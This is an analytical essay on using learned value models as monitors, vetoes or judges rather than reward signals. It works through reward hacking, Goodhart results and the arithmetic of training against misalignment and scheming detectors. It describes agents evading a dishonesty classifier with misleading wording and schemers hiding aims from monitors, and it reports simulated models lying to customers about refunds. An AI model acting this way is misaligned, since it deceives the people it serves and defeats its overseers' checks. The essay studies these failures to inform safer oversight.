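# Using Learned Value Models as Monitors and Judges Rather Than Optimization Targets

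## What a value model is and the jobs it can be given

A value model is a learned system that scores actions, answers or outcomes by how good, acceptable or harmful they are. For example, it might score a message that a shop's chatbot has drafted from 0 to 1 for dishonesty. Developers can use that score to monitor the chatbot, by flagging the message for a person, sending back a criticism or blocking it, or they can train the chatbot to get better scores. The same value model can do both jobs, but only training changes the chatbot itself. Many people who work on AI safety think that monitoring is the safer use, and that a model good enough for monitoring may still be a bad training target.

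The policy is the system being trained or monitored. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard formal version, in which a policy π picks an action a in each state s. The environment then moves to a new state s′ and returns a numerical reward R(s, a, s′). Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, E[Σ γᵗRₜ], where the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. An optimization target is any score that training or search pushes the policy to raise, so a value model that supplies the reward is an optimization target.

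### How developers make a value model

One way to build a value model is to train a classifier on labelled moral scenarios. People write short descriptions of conduct, other people mark them as acceptable or wrong, and the classifier learns to predict the marks. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) used a language model trained this way on ETHICS, a collection of scenarios that spans five ethical frameworks, as an "artificial conscience" for agents that play text games. A fixed set of labels locks in somebody's moral outlook. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this about the separate annotations they wrote for the games, and they advise against using those annotations in deployed systems.

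In a preference comparison, an annotator sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one, without rating either on an absolute scale. Developers then take a pretrained language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number r, and train it so that the probability of preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so a score of 3 has no meaning alone, and a developer who wants the model to block bad answers has to determine the cutoff separately.

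The method that takes the fewest resources requires no new training. A developer gives a general-purpose language model some written principles and a piece of behavior, and asks for a grade. A value model that grades behavior against stated criteria is a judge, and most judges are now prompted language models of this kind. Writing down a function that separates good outcomes from bad ones once looked like a hard research problem. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that GPT-4 could already do this in text nearly as well as an average person, and that anyone could query it.

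### A refund agent and its classifier

Suppose a shop has an AI agent handle its refunds. The agent reads the complaint and the order record, decides whether to pay, and writes to the customer. The shop trained it to keep refund costs down and customers content, so the training can strongly reward a polite lie such as "your return window closed yesterday." One classifier scores every action for dishonesty.

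The example is invented, but language models have reportedly behaved similarly in simulation. Andon Labs runs Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business in which a language model tries to make money over a year. Inc. quotes the company's finding that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 lied to customers about refunds, in one instance over $3.50. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the later Opus 5 reached a record mean balance of $11,182 while ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds. These simulated results don't show what the models would do in a real shop.

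To turn the classifier's score into a decision, the shop has to set a threshold, the score above which an action counts as dishonest. Recall is the share of dishonest actions that score above the threshold, and the false-positive rate is the share of honest actions that do. Say the agent takes 10,000 actions a week, of which 100 are dishonest. At 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate, the classifier flags 90 dishonest actions and 990 honest ones, so one flag in twelve is right. A higher threshold might give 70 correct flags and 99 false alarms. The lower threshold could perhaps be acceptable if an employee reviews the flags, but an automatic block at that setting would hold up 990 honest actions a week.

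Even a classifier that catches every false statement measures something slightly different from dishonesty. *Misalignment classifiers* points out that a wrong answer can be a deception or just a mistake. The transcript alone may not show which, because an agent that misreads the purchase date can send the same message as one that lies about it.

### The jobs, from least pressure to most

Optimization pressure is how hard a procedure searches for behavior that scores well. The refund classifier can create almost none or a great deal, depending on where the shop uses it.

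Flagging actions for a human creates the least optimization pressure. High-scoring actions go to an employee, who can call the customer and fix the problem. The agent never receives the score, so its handling of refunds doesn't change. A value model used this way is a monitor, because people use its scores to flag behavior and not to train the policy. The shop can still create some pressure if it rewrites the agent's instructions every month and keeps whichever version draws the fewest flags, since this amounts to a slow search for instructions that produce low scores.

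When the classifier is used for criticism, the agent gets feedback before the message goes out. The shop's software returns the draft with its score and the offending sentence, and the agent revises it. The feedback shows the agent something about what the classifier reacts to, which it may use during that conversation to remove the lie or to reword it. Until the shop trains the agent on the revised messages, its weights (the numbers inside the network that training adjusts) stay the same, so the next customer meets the same agent.

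A veto is the power to stop a single action before it takes effect. Baum and colleagues propose a "moral shield" that removes any option that conflicts with the agent's recognized duties. The shield applies ranked rules, which a "moral judge" corrects case by case, rather than a classifier's score. They contrast it with a moral reward signal, under which good conduct depends on the agent's own estimate of what will bring the most reward. They left testing the shield to future work.

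For the refund agent, a veto at 90% recall stops 90 of the week's 100 dishonest actions but doesn't change the agent's tendency to act dishonestly. If the agent can keep submitting drafts until one passes, it is searching for a draft the classifier accepts. If it also keeps trying to deny the refund, the draft that passes may well be a lie the classifier misses. Continued training complicates this further. If the agent keeps learning from refund costs while the veto is in place, blocked lies earn no reward but undetected lies still do, so the veto shapes the policy much as a reward would.

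Best-of-n sampling does this kind of search explicitly. The agent writes n drafts, and the software sends the one with the best score. Researchers measure how far this shifts the agent's behavior with the KL divergence, in nats. It is the average, over outputs drawn from the new behavior, of the natural logarithm of how many times more likely each output has become. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n if no drafts tie, or about 0.6 nats for four drafts and 1.8 for sixteen. The agent's weights do not change here either, but customers now see only the highest-scoring drafts.

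The shop could also reserve the classifier for choosing between finished models. It trains several refund agents by different recipes, runs the classifier over a trial week for each, and discards those that fail. In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, Matt MacDermott (2025) supposes that 90% of training recipes produce a misaligned model, meaning one whose aims depart from what its developers intended. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. The odds that a model is aligned start at 10:90 and a pass multiplies them by 90:10, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. On average, the developer trains between five and six models to get one pass.

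Now the developer instead penalizes the model during training for failing the test. MacDermott assumes that a small change to the weights of any misaligned model that fails would let it pass while staying just as misaligned. Training can then simply make that change, and the chance that a model that passes is aligned would fall back to the original 10%. The 50% follows from Bayes' rule, but MacDermott presents the 10% as an intuition about how training would go. The post's analogy is two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. One stops strangers until somebody can translate an English sentence into French, and the other puts up a poster offering the money for the translation. Nearly everyone who answers the poster will have the translation, whether or not they speak French.

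Real selection is messier than the toy case because developers use earlier scores to decide what to try next. This makes choosing between models a weak form of training, and developers can overfit to the test. Their training recipes also tend to succeed or fail together, as a commenter on the post objected. The gain can also be tiny. If 1% of models are aligned and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a pass raises the chance that a model is aligned from 1% to about 2%.

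The classifier comes under the most pressure when it is used as a reward. The shop subtracts the dishonesty score from whatever else the agent earns and runs many thousands of training updates, each of which makes well-scoring behavior a little more likely. This permanently changes the agent. It may stop lying, or it may keep misleading customers in ways that come to score well with the detector, such as telling a customer who found a fault the day after delivery that "our records show no fault reported at delivery". This second outcome is called evasion. It is a case of reward hacking, which means earning a high reward by a route that does not do what the designers wanted the reward to measure. When the reward keeps rising while the behavior it is meant to measure gets worse, the training has reached overoptimization. Developers know about this and limit how hard they optimize. They can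 subtract a penalty for KL divergence from the original policy, and, as the AI safety group Redwood Research notes, they limit the number of reinforcement learning steps because training otherwise exploits flaws in the reward model.

### The claim, and what stands against it

A classifier's accuracy is an average over some set of cases, and training the agent changes that set. Suppose the agent writes 1,000 messages to customers who are owed a refund. Five mislead the customer into giving up, but the classifier scores them as perfectly honest. It scores the other 995 correctly, so it is 99.5% accurate on ordinary traffic. The shop then trains the agent to keep the money and keep its dishonesty score low. Paying a refund loses money, and a lie that the classifier catches raises the score, so messages like the five it missed do best on both counts. A thorough enough search finds such messages,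 and the classifier is then wrong about nearly every message the trained agent writes.

The strongest argument for using a value model as a monitor rather than an optimization target is that it can be accurate on behavior that arises naturally and wrong on behavior found by searching for its errors. This can happen even with a good classifier and an agent that isn't trying to deceive. Formal results on proxies describe when it happens.

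The claim bears directly on Barnett's argument, because Barnett mentions in passing that one could, hypothetically, get a benevolent AI by connecting a good enough value function to a generic maximizer. In a comment on the essay, Vojta Kovarik asked whether a language model's regard for human preferences would survive a large increase in optimization pressure. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the researchers whose views Barnett was discussing, objected that it is much easier to make a machine that predicts what people approve of than one that prefers it. A monitor only needs to predict what people approve of.

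But a monitor doesn't give the policy good aims. Even if it blocked every dishonest message, the refund agent might keep drafting them. Something else has to teach the agent what a good refund decision looks like. The moral shield of Baum and colleagues comes about as close to supplying aims as a veto can. In their example of a delivery robot near a drowning person, the shield blocks every action except those that begin a rescue. However, Baum and colleagues had to assume that somebody supplies the list of rescuing actions for every situation.

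Any training signal will be imperfect too. Neel Nanda, in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals*, argues that all model training applies optimization pressure to some proxy for desired behavior, and sees no reason in principle to allow this for a model's outputs but forbid it for signals from inside the network. On his view, training tends to take the path of least resistance, so a detector only has to be harder to evade than good behavior is to learn. If the agent loses little reward by handling refunds honestly, it may learn to be honest first. Alex Turner, in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two*, likewise argues that a training signal need not be safe for a smart agent to maximize directly, because its purpose is to shape the agent and it can do so without capturing everything the designers want.

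*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, expresses the disagreement as an equation. The odds that a passing model is aligned equal the odds before the test, multiplied by how many times likelier aligned models are to pass than misaligned ones. Training on the test usually lowers the multiplier, but it may also raise the starting odds. With MacDermott's numbers, even training that makes the test useless gives better final odds if it raises the share of aligned models from 10% to more than 50%. The post suggests that this could happen if weak models cannot yet fake the test and the values they form early persist. It offers no measurements, so how often training raises the share this much remains an empirical question. It fairly points out that a company that can afford only one or two full training runs cannot keep discarding models until one passes.

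Nanda considers the loss of a test set the strongest worry on the other side. Developers keep a held-out monitor out of training so that its readings stay informative. The refund shop could have one by building two classifiers and using only one in training. How much the other would reveal depends on whether it makes mistakes on different messages from the first. Two classifiers built from the same labelled examples probably make many of the same mistakes.

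## Theory: why a good classifier can be a bad target

A search for high scores finds inputs the classifier overrates as well as inputs that deserve their scores. How much harm this does depends on the kinds of mistakes the classifier makes and on how hard the procedure searches. In simple cases, we can calculate the harm with a few lines of algebra.

### Selecting on a noisy score

Suppose each message the refund agent might send has a true value X, and the classifier scores it S = X + Z, where Z is an error unrelated to X. S is the dishonesty score reversed, so higher is better. Assume X and Z are both normally distributed. If the shop picks a message because it scored s, how good is that message likely to be?

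For normal quantities, the best estimate of one from another lies on a straight line. The slope is their covariance divided by the variance of the quantity already known. Since X and Z are independent, the covariance of X and S is just Var(X), and the variance of S is Var(X) + Var(Z). This gives

E[X | S = s] = E[X] + (s − E[S]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

With equal variances the fraction is one half. A message that scores four points above average is then expected to be two points better than average, and the other two points are luck. The classifier is still fairly good, since its scores correlate with true value at 0.71. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives the formula as the simplest case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

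In this model, searching harder never lowers true quality. A message that scores ten points above average is still five points better than average. Gao and colleagues point out that their measurements don't fit the model, because true quality first rose and then fell as the score increased. Real errors must therefore violate one of the model's assumptions.

A good classifier may be a bad target because its error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values, though rare, are much more common than they would be under a normal distribution. (Formally, e^(tz) × P(Z > z) grows without limit as z grows, for every t > 0.) *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers outputs that score above a threshold and shows how their expected true value changes as the threshold rises. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected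 true value falls back to the average for all outputs, because nearly every output with a very high score got it through an extreme error. If the error is instead light-tailed and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without bound. Selecting for very high scores could therefore greatly increase true value with one classifier and fail to increase it with another that does equally well on ordinary traffic.

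Kwa and colleagues also measured the scores of two open reward models and found that they mostly looked light-tailed. They then searched for the token sequences that one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, scored highest. A policy that used the best sequence 1% of the time would move about 13 nats from the original policy and gain only two or three hundredths of a point in average reward. These results are reassuring about these two models, but light-tailed scores only suggest light-tailed errors, and a later reward model may differ.

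Kwa and colleagues concede that the other assumption, independence, seems to fail in practice. It fails badly for the refund agent, because the agent's other reward, for keeping the customer's money, favors exactly the lies that the classifier misses. Bounding the classifier's score rules out the extreme errors of the heavy-tailed case, but it doesn't prevent this failure.

### Whether any proxy is safe to maximize

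*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines when raising a proxy reward can never lower the true reward. It calls two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, so that J₁(π) < J₁(π′) while J₂(π) > J₂(π′), where J₁ and J₂ are the expected total rewards under the two functions. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

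"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because the robot earns more by cleaning only the attic than by cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. A reward of 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, with nothing for the kitchen, is unhackable as long as the robot cleans a fixed list of rooms.

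If the robot can toss a coin to decide what to clean, this safe proxy becomes hackable too. A robot that cleans only the attic gets a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic on half the days, gets a lower proxy reward of 0.5 but a higher true reward of 1.5. Skalse and colleagues prove that once policies can randomize freely, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value.

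The proof is short for policies that can toss a coin at the start and stick with the result. If one policy is best by both rewards and another is worst by both, we can mix them by playing the best one with probability λ and the worst one otherwise. Any other policy matches some mixture in true reward, say the one with λ = 0.6, and some mixture in proxy reward, say the one with λ = 0.4. The mixture with λ = 0.5 then has less true reward than this policy and more proxy reward, so the two form a reversed pair. If there are no reversed pairs, the two values of λ must agree for every policy, so the two rewards rank policies identically.

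Considering only policies that already score close to the maximum, or only policies that hardly randomize, doesn't help. But Skalse and colleagues show that a nontrivial unhackable proxy always exists for a finite list of policies. A shop that uses its classifier to choose among five finished refund agents has such a list. The classifier could misorder only ten pairs, and the shop could check them all by hand.

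Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are perhaps best viewed as "auxiliaries to policy learning", not as specifications to optimize. They recommend using such rewards to learn a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment. So they accept training on a value model if someone checks the resulting policy by other means.

They also warn against reading too much into the theorem, because their definition is very strict. One reversed pair makes a proxy hackable, even if no search would reach it. A dishwashing robot could in principle solve climate change instead of washing the dishes, and that possibility alone makes a reward for clean dishes hackable. A hackable proxy also need not lead to hacking in practice.

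*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) draws on a looser definition by Laidlaw and colleagues. A proxy counts as hackable only if it correlates with the true reward on the behavior of a reference policy, such as the model before training, but the policy that maximizes it gets less true reward than the reference policy. Suppose the cleaning robot starts out cleaning each room one day in four, for a true reward of 0.75 a day. Training on the attic alone raises this to at least 1, so the attic reward passes the looser test although it fails the strict one. Many imperfect value models could be worth training on by this standard.

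### Why the true reward rises and then falls

Whether a search runs into a reversed pair depends on the path it takes. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman et al., 2024) describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. Total reward is then a weighted sum of these frequencies, so every reward function corresponds to a direction in the space of frequencies. The frequencies that policies can achieve fill a solid with flat sides. Training moves through this solid in roughly the direction that raises the proxy fastest.

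A two-dimensional example shows how this goes wrong. An agent divides ten hours a day between checking records, writing friendly messages and idling. An hour of checking is worth 3 to customers and an hour of writing is worth 1, but the learned reward gives 1 for checking and 2 for writing. The two reward directions are 45 degrees apart. The agent starts with two hours each of checking and writing, and training adds two hours of writing for every hour of checking until no idle time is left. The agent then checks for four hours and writes for six, which raises the learned reward from 6 to 16 and the true value from 8 to 18. After that, the agent can raise the learned reward only by replacing checking with writing. If it spends all ten hours writing, the learned reward reaches 20 and the true value falls to 10.

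Away from the sides of the solid, following any proxy less than 90 degrees from the true reward increases the true reward. Each time the path meets a side, it has to turn, and the true reward may then rise or fall. A fall is less likely when the angle between the proxy and the true reward is smaller.

Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from this picture. Suppose the developer knows that the true reward is within an angle θ of the proxy. Training should stop once the proxy's gain per unit of distance travelled falls below sin θ times the length of its reward vector, because after that at least one candidate for the true reward would fall. In the sketch, the threshold is sin 45° × √5, or about 1.58. The proxy gains 2.24 per unit of distance on the first leg and only 0.71 on the second, so the rule stops the agent at the corner, where the true value is 18.

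They tested this in small artificial environments, such as grids and random networks of states, with proxies at many distances from the true reward. The true reward began to fall past some level of optimization in 19.3% of the experiments. This percentage depends on the mixture of proxies they sampled, but it means that maximizing a wrong reward often causes no drop. The stopping rule prevented every drop, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It also requires the developer to know θ, and the guarantee no longer holds if the real angle is larger than assumed.

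### What happens to the things a proxy leaves out

Some proxies ignore part of what people care about. A dishonesty classifier, for example, doesn't measure whether customers had to write four times before anyone replied. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell modeled such proxies in 2020, and Neth restates and criticizes their model in *Against Proxy Optimization*. In the model, the state of the world has n features, the proxy depends on only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs. When the proxy is maximized, every feature it leaves out is at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the optimizer could reduce it, use the freed resources to increase a feature the proxy includes, and get a higher score.

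This alone doesn't show that the result is bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a technical condition called compactness and show that true utility then ends up below any given level, provided that the neglected features can fall far enough. Neth thinks this proviso assumes too much. In Neth's example, happiness x and beauty y are nonnegative and must satisfy 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. True utility is x + y, but the proxy counts only happiness. Maximizing the proxy leads to zero beauty and a happiness of about 4.25. True utility therefore falls from 6 to 4.25 if both features start at 3, but rises slightly, from 4 to 4.25, if both start at 2.

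Compactness also excludes every utility function with a lower bound, but a proxy can clearly fail even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth therefore proposes a different condition, Actual Balance, which holds when some neglected feature is above its minimum today and every achievable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. Maximizing the proxy then leads to a worse state than doing nothing. The condition seems plausible for the refund shop. An agent that never answers never lies, but customers would be worse off with it than with an agent that sometimes lies.

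These results describe where optimization ends up, not how quickly it gets there. Neth accepts that optimizing a proxy may raise true utility for a while, and suggests stopping when true utility starts to fall. That requires knowing only whether it is rising or falling, although Neth warns that effects can be delayed or hidden by other causes. The signal to stop has to come from something other than the proxy. A value model kept out of training is one candidate, as long as it covers some of what the proxy leaves out.

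All of these arguments assume a true value that the proxy can miss. Charlie Steiner rejects this assumption in *Goodhart: Endgame*. People are physical systems, and inferring their preferences requires choosing a way to model them. Several models may fit the same person, with no further fact about which one is correct. On this view, we can only compare inferred values with each other. These tend to diverge as optimization pushes the world into strange states, where Steiner thinks the notion of human preferences itself breaks down.

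This changes less for the refund agent than it might seem to. Steiner accepts that the two pictures look alike on easy problems, and whether a return window closed yesterday is an easy problem. Whether silence about a voucher the customer forgot is dishonest is a harder one. Two careful annotators could disagree about it permanently, and a search that maximizes one annotator's classifier can still produce messages that the other finds appalling. Assuming a true value also makes it easier for a proxy to succeed, so a proof that proxies fail even with a definite target offers no reassurance about a vague one.

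If Steiner is right, developers have a reason to compare several value models, because disagreement among them may show that a search has reached unfamiliar options. A commenter on the essay objected that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, especially if people want AI systems to invent new technologies. Neth similarly worries that several proxies used together can all leave out the same thing if nobody knows how to measure it.

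### How hard a veto searches

A veto that blocks a share f of the agent's outputs keeps the relative probabilities of the rest, so every surviving output becomes 1/(1 − f) times as likely. The KL divergence of the new distribution from the original is the logarithm of this factor, −ln(1 − f) nats. For f = 1%, this is about 0.01 nats. The lower of the shop's two thresholds blocked 1,080 of 10,000 actions, a divergence of about 0.11 nats. Best-of-n sampling with n = 1,000 produces a divergence of about 5.9 nats.

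The following table applies the noise model from the start of this section, with X and Z both of variance 1.

| Use of the score | KL divergence (nats) | Most that any output's probability can grow | Average rise in score | Average rise in true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block the worst 1% | 0.01 | 1.01 times | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Best of 4 | 0.64 | 4 times | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| Best of 16 | 1.84 | 16 times | 2.50 | 1.25 |
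| Best of 1,000 | 5.91 | 1,000 times | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| Block all but the best 0.1% | 6.91 | 1,000 times | 4.76 | 2.38 |

The 1% veto is useful because the messages it blocks are on average 1.9 points worse than a typical one. But it blocks so few messages that it barely improves the average, so a developer who wants better messages overall has to select more strictly or train the model.

The last row shows that a veto can also apply strong optimization pressure. A filter that passes only the very highest-scoring outputs applies as much as best-of-1,000, and with heavy-tailed errors it would mostly pass outputs whose scores are inflated by extreme errors. A quantilizer, which Skalse and colleagues list among the alternatives to maximizing a reward, is a middle option that picks at random from the top few percent of outputs. Picking from the top 10% gives a KL divergence of 2.3 nats and makes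 no output more than ten times as likely as before.

The limit on how much any single output can gain is more informative than the comparison in nats alone.

Suppose one message in a million exploits a flaw in the classifier and gets a perfect score. Such messages stay at about one in a million under the 1% veto, but can reach one in a thousand under best-of-1,000. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update starts from the policy the last update produced.

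These figures for the veto assume that a block ends the matter, for instance by sending the case to an employee. Suppose instead that the agent keeps drafting denials for one customer who is owed a refund, and that the classifier misses 5% of them. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, after twenty attempts, and with unlimited attempts it is certain. The KL divergence for this customer is then −ln 0.05, or 3 nats, even if the average over all the shop's customers is still tiny. An agent that also learns why each draft failed can succeed in fewer attempts. Most of the veto's advantage therefore depends on what the software does after a block.

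KL divergence is also a poor way to compare how much different methods optimize. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produces a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n does for a similar amount of optimization. A policy can drift in ways that increase the KL divergence but don't affect the reward.

A small change that targets the largest errors can greatly increase the average error. Suppose a heavy-tailed error exceeds z with probability 1/z², for z above 1, so that its average is 2. Errors above 10,000 then occur in one output in 100 million. A policy that raises this rate to one output in 1,000 increases the average error to about 22. Its KL divergence from the original policy is only 0.0105 nats, slightly more than that of the 1% veto, yet it makes some outputs 100,000 times as likely. Kwa and colleagues use this construction to prove that a limit on KL divergence doesn't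 by itself control heavy-tailed errors.

### Testing models against training them to pass

MacDermott's argument for keeping a misalignment test out of training is about selecting whole models, but similar arithmetic applies. Out of 1,000 candidate models in the example, 810 are misaligned and fail the test. The disagreement is about what training does to these 810. A developer who only tests discards them, while one who trains against the test makes the small change each one needs to pass.

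A formula shows what can happen when developers train a model against a detector of scheming, which means hiding misaligned aims from the developers. Let A be the probability that a training recipe produces an aligned model, W that it produces a schemer the monitor can catch, and U that it produces one the monitor can't catch. Suppose first that training against the monitor eliminates the catchable schemers and has no other effect. The probability of an aligned model becomes A/(A + U), and the probability of an uncatchable schemer becomes U/(A + U). If A, W and U are 60%, 30% and 10%, the probability of an aligned model rises from 60% to 86%, and the probability of an uncatchable schemer rises from 10% to 14%.

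Whether this is a good trade depends on h, the harm a catchable schemer does while monitored, as a fraction of the harm an uncatchable one does. Expected harm is 0.10 + 0.30h without training and 0.143 with it, and the two are equal when h is one seventh. The developer does better to keep the monitor out of training if monitoring prevents more than six sevenths of the harm, but if it prevents less, training is better even under these assumptions, which are unfavorable to it.

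A model that learns not to scheme where the monitor can detect it may also stop scheming elsewhere. Let R be the factor by which training multiplies the ratio of aligned models to uncatchable schemers. The probability of an uncatchable schemer after training is U/(U + RA), which is lower than U only if R is greater than 1 + W/A. With the numbers above, this threshold is 1.5. If R were 3, training would leave 95% aligned models and 5% uncatchable schemers, and the advice to keep the monitor out of training would be wrong.

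The threshold of 1.5 corresponds to the case in which training turns every catchable schemer into an aligned model, and the result is 90% aligned and 10% uncatchable. If training instead turns them all into uncatchable schemers, as MacDermott fears, the result is 60% aligned and 40% uncatchable, and R is 0.25. Even perfectly repairing the models that the monitor catches therefore leaves the risk of an uncatchable schemer unchanged. To reduce that risk, training has to change models that the monitor would never have flagged, perhaps by shaping their aims before they can hide them.

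The formula also implies that a developer should be more cautious when the monitor catches more. If A is 30% and W is 60%, R has to exceed 3, and if training only filters, 25% of the remaining models are schemers the monitor cannot catch. But W is a share of the models that training might produce, so a thousand flagged transcripts from one model are not evidence that W is high.

R is hard to know in advance. A developer could build several monitors whose errors seem unrelated, train against some of them and measure with the rest, but this would show little about situations that none of the monitors covers. Better checks should raise R by making honesty easier than faking. Steiner gives the example of dolphins that get a reward for each piece of litter and learn to tear litter into smaller pieces. The trainer can respond by inspecting the whole pool before rewarding the dolphins. Steiner expects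 this approach to work while people understand what an AI system is doing and to fail dramatically when they don't.

Testing models and discarding the ones that fail is also a form of search. If the developer throws away every model the monitor catches and trains a new one from scratch, and the runs are independent, the survivors are again 86% aligned and 14% uncatchable. In MacDermott's example 18% of models pass, so discarding the rest shifts the distribution over models by −ln 0.18, or 1.7 nats. This can make no kind of model more than 5.6 times as likely, whereas training against the test has no such limit.

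In reality the runs won't be independent. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its approach produces aligned models 20% of the time and a 50% chance that it never does. The average is MacDermott's 10%, so if the first model passes, it has a 50% chance of being aligned. But if five models fail and the sixth passes, the failures are evidence that the approach never works, and the sixth model's chance of being aligned is only 34%.

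The developer could also study the failed models to find out which part of the recipe went wrong. This is probably the best use of them, although each revision optimizes a little more against the test. Still, a pass or fail carries at most one bit of information about the test, so ten runs reveal at most ten bits. Reinforcement learning against the same test, by contrast, gets a score for every output over thousands of updates.

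## Tests of moral judgment: how well learned judges recognize harm

The calculations so far assumed an error rate for the classifier. Researchers measure that rate by collecting descriptions of conduct, asking people to judge them, and counting how often the model's judgments differ from theirs. The result depends heavily on which cases they collect and whom they ask.

### ETHICS and Delphi

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset of over 130,000 examples that tests whether language models can predict widely shared moral judgments about justice, virtue, duty, well-being and commonsense morality. Crowdworkers wrote short scenarios, other workers relabelled them, and the team discarded those that people disagreed about. The longer scenarios came from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the poster was in the wrong, and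 the team kept only posts with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement. ETHICS therefore tests clear cases. For example, "I broke into a building" is labelled as wrong, even though a firefighter might have a good reason to do it.

RoBERTa-large, a small model by current standards, got 90.4% of the ordinary commonsense scenarios right. On a harder test set, which excludes examples that models can solve from superficial cues, it got 63.4%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The best model averaged 71.0% across all five areas and 47.9% on the harder set. Random guessing would average only 24.2%, because in three of the areas a model got credit only for classifying a whole group of related examples correctly.

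A version of RoBERTa-large trained to score how pleasant a situation is made some strange errors. It scored "My cup is half full" at 0.2 and "My cup is half empty" at −1.7. It also ranked winning $100,000 above winning $101,000, and the death of everyone on Earth above a severe car accident. An agent trained to raise this score could do so by describing the same cup differently.

Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released in October 2021, answers free-text questions about everyday conduct. It rates "helping a friend" as good and "helping a friend spread fake news" as bad. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Delphi was trained on 1.7 million judgments, mostly from educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. On new examples, Delphi matched the crowdworkers' labels 92.8% of the time, compared with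 79.5% for GPT-4. But GPT-3's score rose from 60.2% to 82.8% when its prompt included examples, so part of Delphi's lead probably comes from knowing the crowdworkers' labelling conventions.

Jiang and colleagues also tested Delphi on about 8,000 statements that combined 38 human rights with 213 social identities, such as "poor people have the right to own property." Delphi rejected 1.3% of them overall, but 6.07% of those about groups defined by wealth or class. When the statements said that people *should* have the right, Delphi rejected 0.2% overall. It also called eating with the left hand in India normal, although many people there find it offensive. Delphi had trouble with unlawful acts too, and Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes the team's example that being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light.

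### Grading the reasoning as well as the verdict

Several verdicts may be defensible in a real dilemma, so *MoReBench* (2025) grades a model's reasoning rather than whether its verdict matches a label. For 1,000 dilemmas, 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for what good reasoning should do or avoid, each weighted from −3 to +3. A language-model judge then checks the model's reasoning against each criterion. To check whether the criteria favored one conclusion, two groups of experts wrote good arguments for opposite answers to 30 of the dilemmas. The two groups' average scores, 0.53 and 0.55, did not differ significantly.

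On average, fourteen reasoning models from 2025 satisfied 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 47.9% of those about weighing conflicting considerations logically. The 81.1% figure is weak evidence of how well these models would work as monitors, since a model can avoid giving harmful advice without being able to recognize it in another system's output. The grading is also noisy. Measured against expert labels, the judge's F1 score, which combines missed criteria and wrongly credited ones, was 76% in its worst category.

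Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think that these results underrate the models. An open-ended answer may leave out points the model could have raised, so they gave the models the experts' task of writing the criteria. On 100 of the dilemmas, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered between 83.6% and 89.0% of the experts' points, whereas their open-ended answers had scored between 68.2% and 71.9%. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the experts' rubrics broke the benchmark's own rule that criteria should be general. Rewriting these rubrics raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average.

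This is a fair criticism of the benchmark, but I doubt it is good evidence that the models would be good judges.

  

Llama 3.2 3B, a tiny model, covered 81.2% of the experts' points, although its open-ended answers scored only 54.4%. If a model this small nearly matches the best ones, either listing relevant considerations is easy or the measure is too lenient to tell models apart. Zhu and Lazar favor the first explanation, and they accept that organizing the considerations into a sound answer is a separate task. A monitor has to be able to do that task because it must decide whether a particular action is unacceptable.

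Zhu and Lazar also summarize several comparisons of models with people. Dillion and colleagues (2025) found that a language model could rival an expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise. Grizzard and colleagues (2025) found that models' judgments can correlate highly with human ones and still show stable, substantial biases. Such biases matter for a monitor with a fixed threshold, because a judge that rates every action two points harsher than people do would correlate perfectly with them but flag far too many actions.

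### Whether a verdict survives rewording

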